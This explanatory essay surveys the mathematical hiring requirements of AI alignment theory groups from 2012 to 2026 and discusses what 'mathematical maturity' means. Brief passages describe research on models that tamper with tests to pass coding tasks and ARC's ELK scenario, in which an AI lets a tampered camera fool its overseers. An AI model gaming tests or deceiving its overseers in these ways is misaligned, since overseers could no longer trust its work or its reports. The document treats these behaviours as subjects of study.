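# Mathematical requirements in hiring for AI alignment theory

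## What alignment theory is and what "mathematical maturity" means

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. This is difficult partly because developers train large language models instead of specifying their behavior line by line. During training, they adjust billions of numbers inside the model (the weights) until its outputs score well on examples or rewards. The resulting system behaves well wherever developers have looked, but it may have learned a rule that matches the intended one on the training examples and differs from it elsewhere.

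Most alignment researchers work by experiment. For example, they give an existing model a programming task that it could pass by tampering with the tests, and count how often it does. Then they change the training and count again. This gives quick feedback, but only about existing models and situations that somebody thought to try. If a model does something harmful on one input in a million, a test of ten thousand random inputs has about a 99% chance of missing it.

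Alignment theory is research into how AI systems could be made to do what people intend. It relies more on definitions, arguments and proofs than on experiments. A theorem about all systems of some kind also covers those that nobody has built yet, as long as they satisfy its assumptions, but it is often uncertain whether they will.

Some of the organisations that do this work ask applicants for strong mathematics, and some test for it with proofs and puzzles. Whether they are right to depends on what the work involves and what "strong mathematics" means, and discussions of hiring tend to be vague about both.

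### Four steps in a theoretical project

A theoretical project has roughly four steps: choosing a question, finding definitions, stating a conjecture or a counterexample, and proving it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, is trying to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their internal mechanism, which involves all four steps. MATS's page *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, written for prospective research fellows, gives two examples of this work: developing methods that estimate a network's average output, and finding counterexamples to existing methods. A toy version of the problem can be solved by hand.

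One question in alignment theory is whether we can find out what a network does on average without running it on a large sample of inputs. This matters for safety because sampling misses rare behaviour. Many equally precise questions about networks have no bearing on safety, so choosing one takes judgement.

The inputs are independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. An "estimate" is a number that some rule computes from the weights alone, and its error is its distance from the network's true average output. For a single neuron whose weighted sum has standard deviation *s*, the true average output is *s*/√(2π), or about 0.40*s*. If the network's output is a weighted sum of such neurons' outputs, its exact average is the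 same weighted sum of their averages.

This stops working with a second layer of neurons, because that layer's inputs don't follow a bell curve. One could still treat the first-layer neurons as independent of each other and each second-layer sum as bell-shaped, and conjecture that the estimate will always be close. A counterexample has two first-layer neurons with identical weights and *s* = 1, and a second-layer neuron that subtracts one from the other. The difference is always zero, so the true average output is zero. But the proposed rule gives the difference a variance of 2(1/2 − 1/(2π)), about 0.68, and so estimates the average output at 0.33.

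An obvious repair is to track how the neurons vary together. The repaired rule gets this case right but fails on an even simpler one, in which a second-layer neuron copies a single first-layer neuron. The copied value is never negative, so its distribution looks nothing like a bell curve, and the repaired rule gives an average of 0.48 when the true average is 0.40.

**The proof.** By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, nearly independent contributions approximately follows a bell curve. A better conjecture therefore covers only networks in which every second-layer neuron adds up many such contributions, and it bounds the error. Proving that bound is the part of the project that resembles a mathematics paper, and it may be hard. But the restriction that makes the theorem true may also exclude the trained networks that prompted the question, in which case the researchers have to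 return to their definitions.

Real projects loop in this way all the time, and many spend most of their time in the first two steps. Dovetail (2026), a small research group advertising a ten-week fellowship, describes many of its ideas as "pre-mathematical", meaning that the first job is to translate them into a suitable formalism. Conceptual work is choosing questions, drawing distinctions and finding flaws in plans before anyone has put anything into mathematics. Formalisation is turning an informal idea into definitions that one can prove things about. Someone can be very good at proving bounds but have no sense of which bounds are worth proving, or the reverse.

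### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, is the oldest of the relevant groups, and its early research drew heavily on logic and decision theory. It now puts most of its effort into communication and policy rather than mathematics, and describes its work as research and public outreach to help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. In 2026 it announced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and updated a memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI governance. MIRI's old recruiting material helps document the field's history but is a poor guide to who is hiring now.

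ARC is still a theoretical group. Most of the projects it offers are mathematical, a smaller number involve coding a proposed algorithm to see how it performs, and some are closer to philosophy.

The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is an Israeli non-profit that has supported Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Learning theory is the mathematics of what a system can infer from data, and how much data and computation it needs to do so. Kosoy is trying to use it to build a general theory of agents that would provide guarantees about alignment.

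Timaeus, another non-profit, uses singular learning theory to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training. The theory is a branch of statistics that borrows from algebraic geometry, and Timaeus combines it with many experiments.

Dovetail works on agent foundations, which tries to define mathematically what an agent is. The group focuses especially on what it means for an agent to contain a model of the world. Its results are purely mathematical, although it expects the theorems to apply to machine-learning systems. Dovetail has no office. A grant from the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency pays for its current fellowship.

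MATS is a fellowship programme that places people with mentors, including ARC researchers, for supervised research. Theory is one of its tracks, alongside empirical work, policy and governance, strategy and forecasting, systems security, biosecurity, and founding new organisations.

### Four kinds of mathematical ability

When an employer in this field says that it wants someone "good at maths", it may have any of four things in mind.

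Knowledge of particular fields is the easiest to describe. Dovetail's work draws on dynamical systems, probability, information theory, measure theory and ergodic theory, among others. Its list also includes algorithmic information theory, where one result is that no program can compute, for every string, the length of the shortest program that prints it. People can look such things up or take a course. At ARC, according to the biographies that MATS publishes, Jacob Hilton wrote a doctorate in set theory, Victor Lecomte did research in computational complexity, and Mike Winer comes from statistical physics. None of those subjects is the theory of neural networks, so ARC evidently lets people learn that field after they arrive, though these examples are little evidence of whether they could have managed without any research training.

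Mathematical maturity is the ability to read, write and check proofs, to learn unfamiliar mathematics alone, and to tell a precise statement from a vague one. One example is the claim that a continuous function on an interval always has a largest value. A student who knows a lot of mathematics may recognise a textbook theorem and agree, but a mature reader asks whether the interval includes its endpoints. If it does not, the claim is false. For example, the function *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 gets as close to 1 as you like but never reaches it, so it has no largest value. A reader with the same habit would find the two bad networks in the toy problem.

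Competition mathematics means solving set problems within a time limit. The best-known contest is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. A famous problem from 1988 is to prove that if *a* and *b* are positive integers and *ab* + 1 divides *a*² + *b*², then the quotient is a perfect square. Few contestants solved it, but the setters had already chosen the question, made it exact and checked that a solution of reasonable length existed, so contestants started near the end of the four steps.

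Research-level mathematics is the ability to state and prove new, non-trivial theorems, and people usually show it with a doctorate or published papers. Hilton's thesis in set theory is an example. A research problem has no setter who already knows the answer, so the statement may be false, or true but too hard to prove, and finding out can take years. Garrity (2014), in *Using Mathematical Maturity to Shape our Teaching, our Careers and our Departments*, says doctoral students have to learn to live with the frustration of this uncertainty as well as gain expertise in one narrow branch.

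Most people who have one of the four also have others, which is one reason employers treat them as one. But a person can have one and lack another. An olympiad medallist may never have had to decide what was worth proving, and a specialist with many papers may learn slowly outside their field.

### Where "mathematical maturity" comes from, and why it is hard to measure

Maturity is the only one of the four that both ARC and Dovetail ask for by name, and it is the vaguest. University mathematics lecturers use the phrase to warn students off a course, or to explain why two students with the same marks are not equally ready for the next one. Textbooks also use it as a prerequisite. Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a standard textbook for a second course in the subject, assumes nothing beyond "the usual demand for suitable mathematical maturity".

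The idea of mathematical maturity goes back at least to 1900, when the American Mathematical Society discussed how colleges should prepare students for graduate work. According to *The Undergraduate Mathematical Curriculum* (1900), the report of that discussion, a Professor Young asked for "mathematical independence". In what is still one of the better definitions, Young described this as enough command of the subject that students believe a result only on the authority of their own reason and know how to apply it correctly. Young added that even a young pupil could have this within a narrow range. By the 1980s the phrase "mathematical maturity" was common enough for Steen (1983) to open *Developing Mathematical Maturity* by joking about it with Justice Potter Stewart's remark on obscenity, "I can't define it, but I know it when I see it." Garrity, who ran a programme for new teachers at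 Williams College for seven years, found nothing comparable in other disciplines, except perhaps the "language readiness" of foreign-language departments.

One problem is that people use "mathematical maturity" for very different levels of ability. Garrity describes a kind of maturity for every age. Sixth-graders should expect mathematics to make sense, final-year undergraduates should be able to recognise and produce rigorous proofs, and students early in graduate school should be able to learn new mathematics fast. For Steven Krantz, in *A Mathematician Comes of Age* (2012), a mature person can read, analyse and evaluate proofs and, above all, create them. Soutter, McKubre-Jordens and Brogt (2018), in *Mathematical maturity*, interpret the book as setting a standard that most doctoral students would not meet. A reviewer for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) could not tell whether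 Krantz thought that non-mathematicians could be mature at all. That question has practical importance for employers that, like ARC, also consider physicists and computer scientists. An applicant who reads "mathematical maturity required" cannot know which of these levels the employer means.

Soutter and colleagues surveyed professional mathematicians to find a definition of mathematical maturity that could be measured and taught. They sent out six open questions, partly through a large conference in Atlanta in 2017, and got 93 usable replies. Most respondents defined maturity in terms of ways of thinking, such as abstraction and fluency in the language of mathematics. When asked how to measure it, they most often named tests and exams, while some thought it could not be measured or would not answer. The most common way they reported recognising it in practice was by talking to students and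 watching them work.

Those last two answers do not fit together well, and the sample questions that respondents supplied add to the mismatch. More than 50 of the 68 questions required an understanding of proof, and only one asked the student to explain some mathematics to a less advanced student. So these mathematicians recognise maturity largely in conversation but would test for it largely with proofs, and the two methods may not pick out the same people. The exact counts deserve little weight because the survey is small, the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and a single person coded the answers to each question. Still, a hiring team that likes a candidate's conversation and then sets a proof test faces the same mismatch. Soutter and colleagues concluded that maturity amounts to expertise in general, that the notion is too nebulous to guide teaching, and that departments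 should not use it as a prerequisite, even informally.

Braun (2019), in *Precise Definitions of Mathematical Maturity*, objects instead that the phrase combines several separate things into one verdict. A student who has good technique but gives up too early and one who persists but has no confidence in any answer may both hear that they are "not mature", which helps neither. Braun wants teachers to say which part is missing: the understanding, the working habits, or the attitude to one's own work. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, notes that a student can also be an advanced reader in one area of mathematics and a novice in another, so a test in the candidate's own field will overstate their general level and a test far from it will understate it.

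Glickenstein also points out that faculty rarely state their criteria for maturity as precisely as a syllabus, and that a student can do well on a written exam by reproducing a rehearsed proof without showing whether they could find the gap in a flawed one. The proposed remedy is to replace the single judgement with a different kind of task for each component skill. For formalisation, the student has to write out an ordinary prose statement exactly, or say which hypothesis is missing. For proof checking, the student has to locate the first serious gap in a flawed proof. For what Glickenstein calls definition sense, the student compares rival definitions of the same notion and says which is too weak, too strong or circular. This last task is the closest to the second step of a theoretical project, and olympiad papers and standard proof exams contain little of it.

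## What theory organisations have asked of applicants, 2012 to 2026

Written requirements for posts in alignment theory have varied widely since 2012. One employer wanted the talent of an olympiad medallist, another wanted original theorems, and some have set no formal qualifications. Most of the variation is between posts, sometimes at the same organisation in the same year. There is no steady trend towards more mathematics or less, although ARC moved towards people with theoretical training as its research changed.

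### MIRI, 2012 to 2024

The oldest and best-known demand dates from June 2012, when the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI the following year, published a plan titled *Building toward a Friendly AI team*. "Friendly AI" was its name for a self-improving AI with humane values. The institute wanted people who were "especially skilled in maths, probably at the IMO medal-winning level", because they would have to create a lot of new mathematics. They also had to be trustworthy, altruistic, determined, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing the risk from AI.

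The institute thought that almost no one on Earth might meet all these criteria. It considered mathematical ability harder to change than the other traits. So it proposed to start with people who had the ability, train them in rationality and the risks of AI, and try out the most promising for three months.

The plan was for a team that did not yet exist. When a commenter objected that many able people never enter the olympiad, the plan's author replied that "medal-winning level" described a level of ability and did not require a medal. People in the discussion named two comparable signs: a high score in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and a top mark in the mathematics SAT at an early age. One commenter, a medallist, wrote that most people at this level have no medal and that some medallists are below it. This commenter suggested "top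 0.01%" as more exact, and suspected that the institute had partly wanted to avoid being exact.

MIRI turned to mathematical research in 2013, and its appeal for help that spring did not mention the olympiad. MIRI (2013) asked its supporters to send it "smart, productive mathematicians with the right kind of background", though it was not sure it would hire any of them. A small research workshop cost about $5,000. MIRI thought it would learn more about how to produce this research by running several workshops, with different people and formats, than by hiring.

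The workshops soon became the route to a research job at MIRI. In February 2014 MIRI told would-be mathematics researchers to apply for a workshop instead of applying directly for the job. By April, MIRI (2014) was "actively hiring" a mathematics researcher and taking workshop applications year-round.

Applicants also needed an invitation to a workshop, and MIRI published figures on who received one. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 227 people applied between June and December 2013, not counting spam and people who were clearly incapable of mathematical research. By the end of the year, MIRI had processed 180 of these applications and considered 60 applicants promising, and 23 of those 60 attended a workshop that year. In total, 35 researchers attended the year's workshops. Fifteen had a doctorate, nine of them in mathematics, and only three held a faculty post at assistant professor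 level or above.

Most participants got in without a doctorate. One of them, Nate Soares, who later led MIRI, had prepared by working through several textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses. But MIRI expected to hire only two of the 35 participants. Almost all the participants were under 30 and had few publications, and MIRI wanted more experienced people who would know more of the existing results and formal tools.

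In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which dates mostly from 2015, Soares wrote that people usually joined the team by attending a workshop or by making progress on the research independently, for example by solving an open problem from MIRI's online forum. A new result could therefore get someone noticed, but it was not required. Soares advised beginners to learn basic set theory, computability, logic and probability, and then to study one research topic in depth, but he did not ask for a degree.

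Some jobs at MIRI needed a different skill, functional programming. *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016) advertised a theoretical project to build theorem provers that could prove things about systems much like themselves. MIRI asked for functional programming experience, preferably in a language such as Agda, Coq or Lean, where a program's types can express mathematical statements. It did not ask for a doctorate or published theorems.

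Two years later MIRI (2018) had begun a new line of research that involved building software to test its ideas, and it now wanted engineers as well as mathematicians. Applicants had to "natively think in math or code" and be as capable as a very good Google programmer. They did not need a doctorate, a background in machine learning, any research experience or "a 1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny". That last phrase may have been a response to the reputation MIRI had acquired since 2012.

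MIRI also said that it had previously required an "extremely close fit" on research taste, meaning judgement about which problems and approaches are worth pursuing, but now required only a fairly close one. For some years, then, MIRI's hardest requirement may not have been mathematical, since an excellent mathematician who disagreed with it about which problems mattered would have been a poor candidate.

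In the same announcement, Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". This is the closest any of these recruiting documents comes to a claim that only mathematicians can contribute, but it was about MIRI's own projects, and Soares was explaining that it was no longer true.

MIRI then gradually left the field. It began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020, and in June 2024 it announced that it was parting with its Agent Foundations team because its leaders had become pessimistic that such work would produce enough in time. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) was seeking communications specialists and technical governance researchers.

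### ARC's change between 2022 and 2026

ARC's first public hiring round, for early 2022, was about as open as a round can be at a theory organisation. ARC was then working mainly on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report honestly what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. Researchers proposed a training method and then looked for a situation in which it would fail.

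ARC had two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to add one or two more. It wanted, above all, people who were excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples, and it was open to applicants with no research background. It listed several things that might make someone an especially good fit, including creativity and experience of "designing algorithms, proving theorems, or formalizing concepts". Its example of creativity was already having ideas about ELK, "even if they don't work".

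ARC was still hard to get into. It encouraged people who were unsure to apply and said that it did not mind reading a lot of applications, but it had very few places. It selected people mainly through several interviews and a paid day of sample work, which it described in the version of the advert that it posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers.

In its 2023 hiring round, ARC wrote that it had "more of a need" than before for people with a strong theoretical background, for example in mathematics, physics or computer science. By then its research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. ARC remained open to applicants with no research record.

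The procedure changed more than the wording did. The 2022 process started with an interview, while the 2023 process started with a take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles. An applicant with good ideas about alignment but weak mathematics could have explained those ideas to an interviewer in 2022, but would probably have had to pass the test first in 2023.

ARC offered visiting posts of one to three months and expected to invite about half of the visitors to stay full-time. It could also hire people directly into full-time posts, but expected to do this only for those with a "legible research track-record", which presumably means one that an outsider can easily assess.

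ARC has kept this arrangement. It now takes visiting researchers throughout the year, typically for ten weeks, and most of its team members first came as visitors. ARC has "significantly higher requirements" for direct appointment to a permanent post, but does not specify them. Experience with machine-learning experiments helps but is not necessary.

ARC now writes that most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background. Perhaps the test rejects nearly everyone else, or perhaps few others apply. It is impossible to tell without knowing how many people from each background applied. In four years, theoretical training went from one possible advantage to being typical of successful candidates, but ARC never made it a formal requirement.

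ARC is most exact about the level it wants when it recruits beginners. For its current stream at MATS, it asks for mathematical maturity and a background in mathematics, physics or computer science "at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university". This gives applicants a standard to compare themselves with, and a student at an unranked university could meet it. But ARC does not say which ranking it means, or whether it gives more weight to the courses a student has taken or to what the student can do.

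In an earlier version of its MATS stream, ARC asked for the level of a strong undergraduate mathematics major. It also required the ability to do productive research without a formal problem statement, because its researchers spend much of their time looking for the right formalisation. ARC now lists that ability as "preferred", and treats good technical communication and an interest in its wider agenda as essential. Its mathematical standard for beginners is roughly unchanged, but it accepts a wider range of subjects. A separate MATS stream in London, on closely related mathematics, has the same undergraduate standard and also lists the ability to work without a formal problem statement as preferred.

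### ALTER, Dovetail and Timaeus

The strictest demand came in 2022, the same year as ARC's most open round, and was for one researcher to work on the learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy's *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* required a "track record in mathematical research, including proving non-trivial original theorems". Kosoy expected the typical candidate to have a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical computer science or theoretical physics, but required only the knowledge and skills, not the diploma. In reply to a reader's question, Kosoy said that knowledge of alignment was useful but not strictly necessary.

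The post was unusually independent. The researcher would choose among the agenda's open problems or propose a new direction. One of the problems was to develop a theory of how an agent can learn by trial and error when some of its mistakes are irreversible. The researcher would be expected to get results "with minimal or no guidance", so someone who had never proved a new theorem would have had little help learning how.

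For its 2026 fellowship, Dovetail considered anyone from enthusiastic undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, as well as people outside universities, provided they were ready to begin research at the level of graduate mathematics. It required no other particular knowledge and did not ask for a record of proving theorems. The undergraduates it had met at this level had all developed their skills beyond what a science or engineering degree teaches, so an ordinary good student would probably fall short. Dovetail set the same standard in 2025, in almost the same words.

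Dovetail's founder had been even more flexible in 2024, when he was recruiting one person to work with him. In *Work with me on agent foundations* he wrote that this person could be something like an intern, a postdoc or even his mentor, depending on who applied. He had not taken the usual academic path and judged his own mathematics to be at about the level of a second-year graduate student, but he was confident in his research taste.

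Timaeus asks for more formal training, at least from its theorists. In early 2025 Timaeus wanted a research lead with a doctorate or equivalent research experience. In April 2026 Timaeus advertised for three research scientists and one research engineer, and described three kinds of scientist:

- A theorist extends the mathematics of singular learning theory. Timaeus wanted a graduate degree, preferably a doctorate, in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science, and someone comfortable with proving theorems and connecting them to predictions about real models.
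- An experimentalist needs strong machine-learning programming skills and enough theory to follow the research direction.
- A computational statistician needs deep expertise in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from complicated probability distributions.

All three, including the experimentalist, also needed a strong mathematical background. The engineer needed a bachelor's degree or the equivalent in a subject such as computer science or physics, and a strong record in software. Timaeus set no separate mathematical requirement for the engineer.

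Timaeus accepted "equivalent experience" in place of a graduate degree in the list of requirements for all its scientists, but did not repeat this in the theorist's own list. It is therefore unclear from the advert whether a self-taught mathematician could qualify for the theorist role.

Timaeus also began its list for the theorist by saying it was "primarily looking for mathematical maturity". ARC uses the same phrase for the level of a strong undergraduate, and Dovetail uses it for readiness to start graduate-level research. Mathematicians have complained about this vagueness in their own departments, and here it could easily lead someone to apply for an unsuitable job or to rule out one they could do.

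### Three strengths of demand

These requirements fall roughly into three groups. Some employers want a research record. Others want mathematical maturity and will accept people who have proved nothing new. Under the weakest requirements, mathematics is an advantage or one of several ways to qualify.

| Year | Post | What the employer asked for | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Planned team in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* | Skill "probably at the IMO medal-winning level" | Talent, without a record |
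| 2014 | Mathematics researcher at MIRI | Application to a research workshop first | Maturity |
| 2016 | Type theory fellow at MIRI | Functional programming experience | Advantage |
| 2018 | Researchers and engineers at MIRI | Thinking naturally in mathematics or code; no doctorate or research experience | Advantage |
| 2022 | Researcher at ARC | Enthusiasm for proposing algorithms and counterexamples | Advantage |
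| 2022 | Researcher at ALTER, with Kosoy | Non-trivial original theorems; no diploma | Record |
| 2023 | Visiting researcher at ARC | Preferably a strong theoretical background; no research record | Maturity |
| 2023 | Direct full-time appointment at ARC | A research record that is easy to assess | Record |
| 2026 | Visiting researcher at ARC | No fixed rule, but most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background | Maturity |
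| 2026 | Fellow with ARC at MATS | Level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university | Maturity |
| 2026 | Fellow at Dovetail | Readiness for research at graduate level | Maturity |
| 2026 | Theorist at Timaeus | Graduate degree, preferably a doctorate | Between maturity and record |
| 2026 | Engineer at Timaeus | Bachelor's degree or equivalent in a relevant field; strong software skills | Advantage |

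Some of these classifications are debatable. MIRI never wrote down a mathematical standard for its workshops, so "maturity" is inferred from the people it invited. For its direct route, ARC asks for a research record but does not mention theorems. The Timaeus theorist falls between two groups because a doctorate in mathematics normally includes new theorems and a master's degree often does not.

The 2012 demand fits worst. About 550 students took part in that year's IMO and roughly half won medals, so it described a very small group. Yet a gifted 17-year-old with no research experience could have met it, while a productive mathematician who thinks slowly might not have. One participant in the 2012 discussion proposed original research as a better sign of ability. Another replied that it was reasonable for the institute to target young people, that they seldom have original research, and that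 when they do, it is hard to separate the student's contribution from the supervisor's.

ALTER is the only employer in the table that explicitly required original theorems. Employers have generally asked for a research record when they expected someone to work alone or were offering a permanent job straight away, and for mathematical maturity when they were offering a short, supervised appointment. ARC does both. It can see how a person does research during a ten-week visit, so visitors do not need the evidence that a direct appointment would require. With so few organisations, this is only a pattern, and the Timaeus posts fit it loosely.

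A requirement for one post is therefore not a claim about who can contribute to alignment. Even in 2013, when MIRI put mathematics first, one of its researchers, Carl Shulman, was to spend nearly the whole year on strategy. MIRI believed that some of the central problems were still philosophical and that nobody yet knew how to state them precisely. It preferred mathematics that year partly because good philosophical work was hard to buy.

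Mentors in the 2026 theory track at MATS set their own requirements, which vary widely. For the track as a whole, MATS asks for "deep mathematical maturity", ideally shown in written work, and says that strong candidates have come from formal philosophy and economic theory as well as from mathematics and physics. One stream, on theories of deep learning, calls for the tools of statistical physics or nonlinear dynamical systems. Another, on how groups of agents model, threaten and merge with each other, has "No required qualifications" and looks for very clear and curious thinking, which applicants may demonstrate however they like.

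Abram Demski, who supervises a stream on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, rates an applicant's fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Demski is more lenient than this formula, which would give a score of zero to anyone who entirely lacked either skill. A person with excellent philosophical depth and almost no mathematics could be an acceptable fit, though they would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs. An excellent mathematician with no philosophy could also be acceptable, but might have trouble seeing which assumptions and theorems are useful.

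## Does the work need research-level mathematics?

One mentor at MATS would accept a philosopher with almost no mathematics, while ALTER would consider only people who had proved original theorems. Either one of them is wrong about what alignment theory needs, or the two jobs have different requirements.

There are four arguments that people need research-level mathematics to contribute, and they support different conclusions. All four are about whether the mathematics is necessary, not whether it is enough or whether great mathematicians choose the right problems.

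### Four arguments that it does

The simplest argument that the work needs research-level mathematics is that these groups want to produce theorems. Kosoy made this case to Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*. She wants a rigorous definition of an aligned agent, and then algorithms that provably meet it. Without a proof, she would settle for a conjecture with strong evidence, like those cryptographers rely on. She does not think experiments can replace this, because trends measured in today's systems may not hold when behaviour changes abruptly or developers switch to different algorithms.

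MIRI held a similar view in its early years. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion from 2026, recalls MIRI saying around 2012 to 2014 that alignment was more of a mathematical problem than a programming one. MIRI wanted mathematicians because it expected the main job to be turning philosophical problems into mathematics and then solving them. It could find no standard course or textbook that taught this skill, so its list of recommended courses left it out.

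A research group whose end product is a theorem needs somebody who can prove theorems, but that does not mean everyone in the group must be able to.

A better argument is that formalisation exposes errors that are easy to miss in prose. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, gave the example of causality in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013). Philosophers argued for centuries about whether anyone could learn what causes what, and some thought this always required an experiment. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed that observational data alone are sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from such data in seconds.

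A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose rain and a garden sprinkler both wet the grass, and the sprinkler runs on a timer, regardless of the weather. Over the whole year, rain and the sprinkler are unrelated. But on days when the grass is wet, a clear sky makes it almost certain that the sprinkler ran. If the wet grass had somehow caused both, rain and the sprinkler would be related overall, and unrelated once you knew the state of the grass. So you can tell from the data which way the causes run, given some assumptions, such as that no hidden factor influences both. Anyone who reasoned only from the slogan "correlation is not causation", good as it is, would have missed this.

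Kosoy described a similar experience with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any set of values, so a very capable AI need not be nice. She was convinced only once she saw how to write it mathematically, with values as a function and an agent as something that maximises it. She now thinks the thesis is obvious. The mathematics made her confident that the argument was not just "hand waving", but it did not lead her to a new conclusion.

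Muehlhauser's essay also warns that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. His example was Solomonoff induction, a formal rule for prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Some sophisticated thinkers had declared that it solved the problem of how to learn from experience, and Muehlhauser thought they were wrong for rather subtle reasons. Kosoy's complaints about AIXI, an idealised agent that uses this rule, include that no computer could run it and that it assumes the outside world is simpler than the agent itself. A reader who could follow every line of the mathematics might still miss the second fault, because it lies in the assumptions. The causality story itself includes several centuries of useful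 work by philosophers, who clarified ideas such as probability and counterfactuals before anyone had a theorem.

Some people also defend mathematical requirements on the grounds that good mathematics may be the best available evidence that an idea has substance and will last. Alignment theory has no quick way to test ideas, since most of the systems it concerns do not exist yet. Trying to prove something surprising with an idea usually exposes any vagueness in it.

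Treating mathematics as a sign of good alignment research is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but it is a weak argument that the work needs mathematics. Some good alignment research contains none, so the sign misses it. The sign is also useful only to people who can tell good mathematics from bad, which takes a detailed understanding of the subject. A correct theorem about a useless definition looks just as impressive as one about a good definition. Defenders of foundational research point out that machine-learning researchers now study safety problems that theorists identified years earlier. That is a success, but the theorists may have contributed the problems more than any proofs.

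The last argument is about cost. A master's student with a good mathematical background asked whether to apply for the ALTER job and was told that Kosoy and her colleagues wanted people "already able to contribute at a very high level". They offered to talk separately about funding for further study. *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship* describes a three-month programme Kosoy planned for newcomers to her agenda. She expected to accept two to four people, do most of the mentoring herself and hold weekly video calls. Even for this she required original theorems and planned to send applicants a test with several mathematics problems. The programme did not happen that year because she could not get the funding.

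In university departments, many supervisors share the work of training researchers over many years. Mathematical alignment has little of this shared training. According to *Public call for interest in mathematical alignment*, most of the work takes place outside universities, and the researchers are scattered and often do not publish it. Teaching the basics takes less effort. *Announcement learning theory online course* advertised a six-week introduction to Kosoy's area, at four hours a week, for people at the level of a university mathematics major, with or without the degree. A collaborator of Kosoy's with a mathematics doctorate gave the lectures. But someone who finishes such a course still needs a problem of the right size and someone to notice their mistakes.

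This argument gives an employer the best reason of the four to reject a particular beginner. It is also the weakest evidence of what the beginner could do, because its conclusion would change if there were more supervisors.

### ARC from 2021 to 2026

ARC is a good test of these arguments because it is a small organisation that has moved from prose to proofs within what it regards as one line of research.

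*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces its problem with a hypothetical AI that operates a high-security vault containing a diamond. The AI predicts what the cameras will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted images look good to people. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a tampered camera showing it in place. To predict that image correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the camera would be wrong. The problem is to train a second component, the "reporter", to tell people that the camera would be wrong.

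The search for a training strategy was a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder might suggest training the reporter on easy cases, where people know what happened, and hoping that it stays honest on hard ones. The breaker would reply that two different reporters could do equally well on the easy cases. One translates what the AI has worked out into human terms, and the other reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when something fools the person, and those are the cases where an honest reporter is needed.

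The builder could then ask a human operator to tamper with the camera and label the result truthfully. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, because the operator knows about a trick that the viewer doesn't. The breaker answers with a reporter that draws the best conclusions any human could draw from the video. This reporter would spot every trick a human operator might think of, but miss one that relied on physics no human understands. The report goes on like this for many rounds.

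"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" contains no theorems. To follow it, a reader needs to know what a conditional probability is, what a Bayes net is (a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached), and that training favours whatever scores well. Christiano and colleagues allowed themselves to leave a step informal only if they expected that they could make it precise on demand, as mathematicians do when they leave out routine parts of a proof. That takes mathematical maturity, which a strong undergraduate could have.

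The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. In an early round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and paid a total of $70,000 to eight of them. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics. Holden Karnofsky, who had spent most of his career evaluating charities, would have received $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. He had spent 20 to 30 hours altogether. So someone from outside mathematics could produce work that ARC was willing to pay for, although Karnofsky did not think his proposals were substantive progress on alignment.

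ARC next searched for definitions. It suspected that it could catch the tampered camera if it could explain why the AI normally makes the predictions it does. A picture of a diamond that arises for some other reason would then stand out. An explanation of a whole neural network is unlikely to be a strict proof, so ARC needed a looser kind of argument. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked to the informal arguments that mathematicians use to guess what is true before they can prove it.

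Prime numbers give a simple example. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If you treat *n* and *n* + 2 as independent, both should be prime about once in 190 tries, and there are in fact many such pairs. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for *n* and *n* + 1, but one of those two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Once someone points this out, a sensible person drops the estimate to zero. Christiano and colleagues wanted a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that takes arguments of this kind as input and revises its estimate as a sensible person would, without letting spurious arguments distort it.

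They presented this as an open problem. They listed conditions that any good estimator should satisfy, and described a simple candidate that turned out to be inadequate. Writing such a paper takes wide reading in mathematics and a good sense of when a definition is too weak or too strong, but its main contribution is a question. ARC has since had to return to this stage. Its *Research update* considers a formal version of the idea that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, rejects that version, and leaves open what the right version is.

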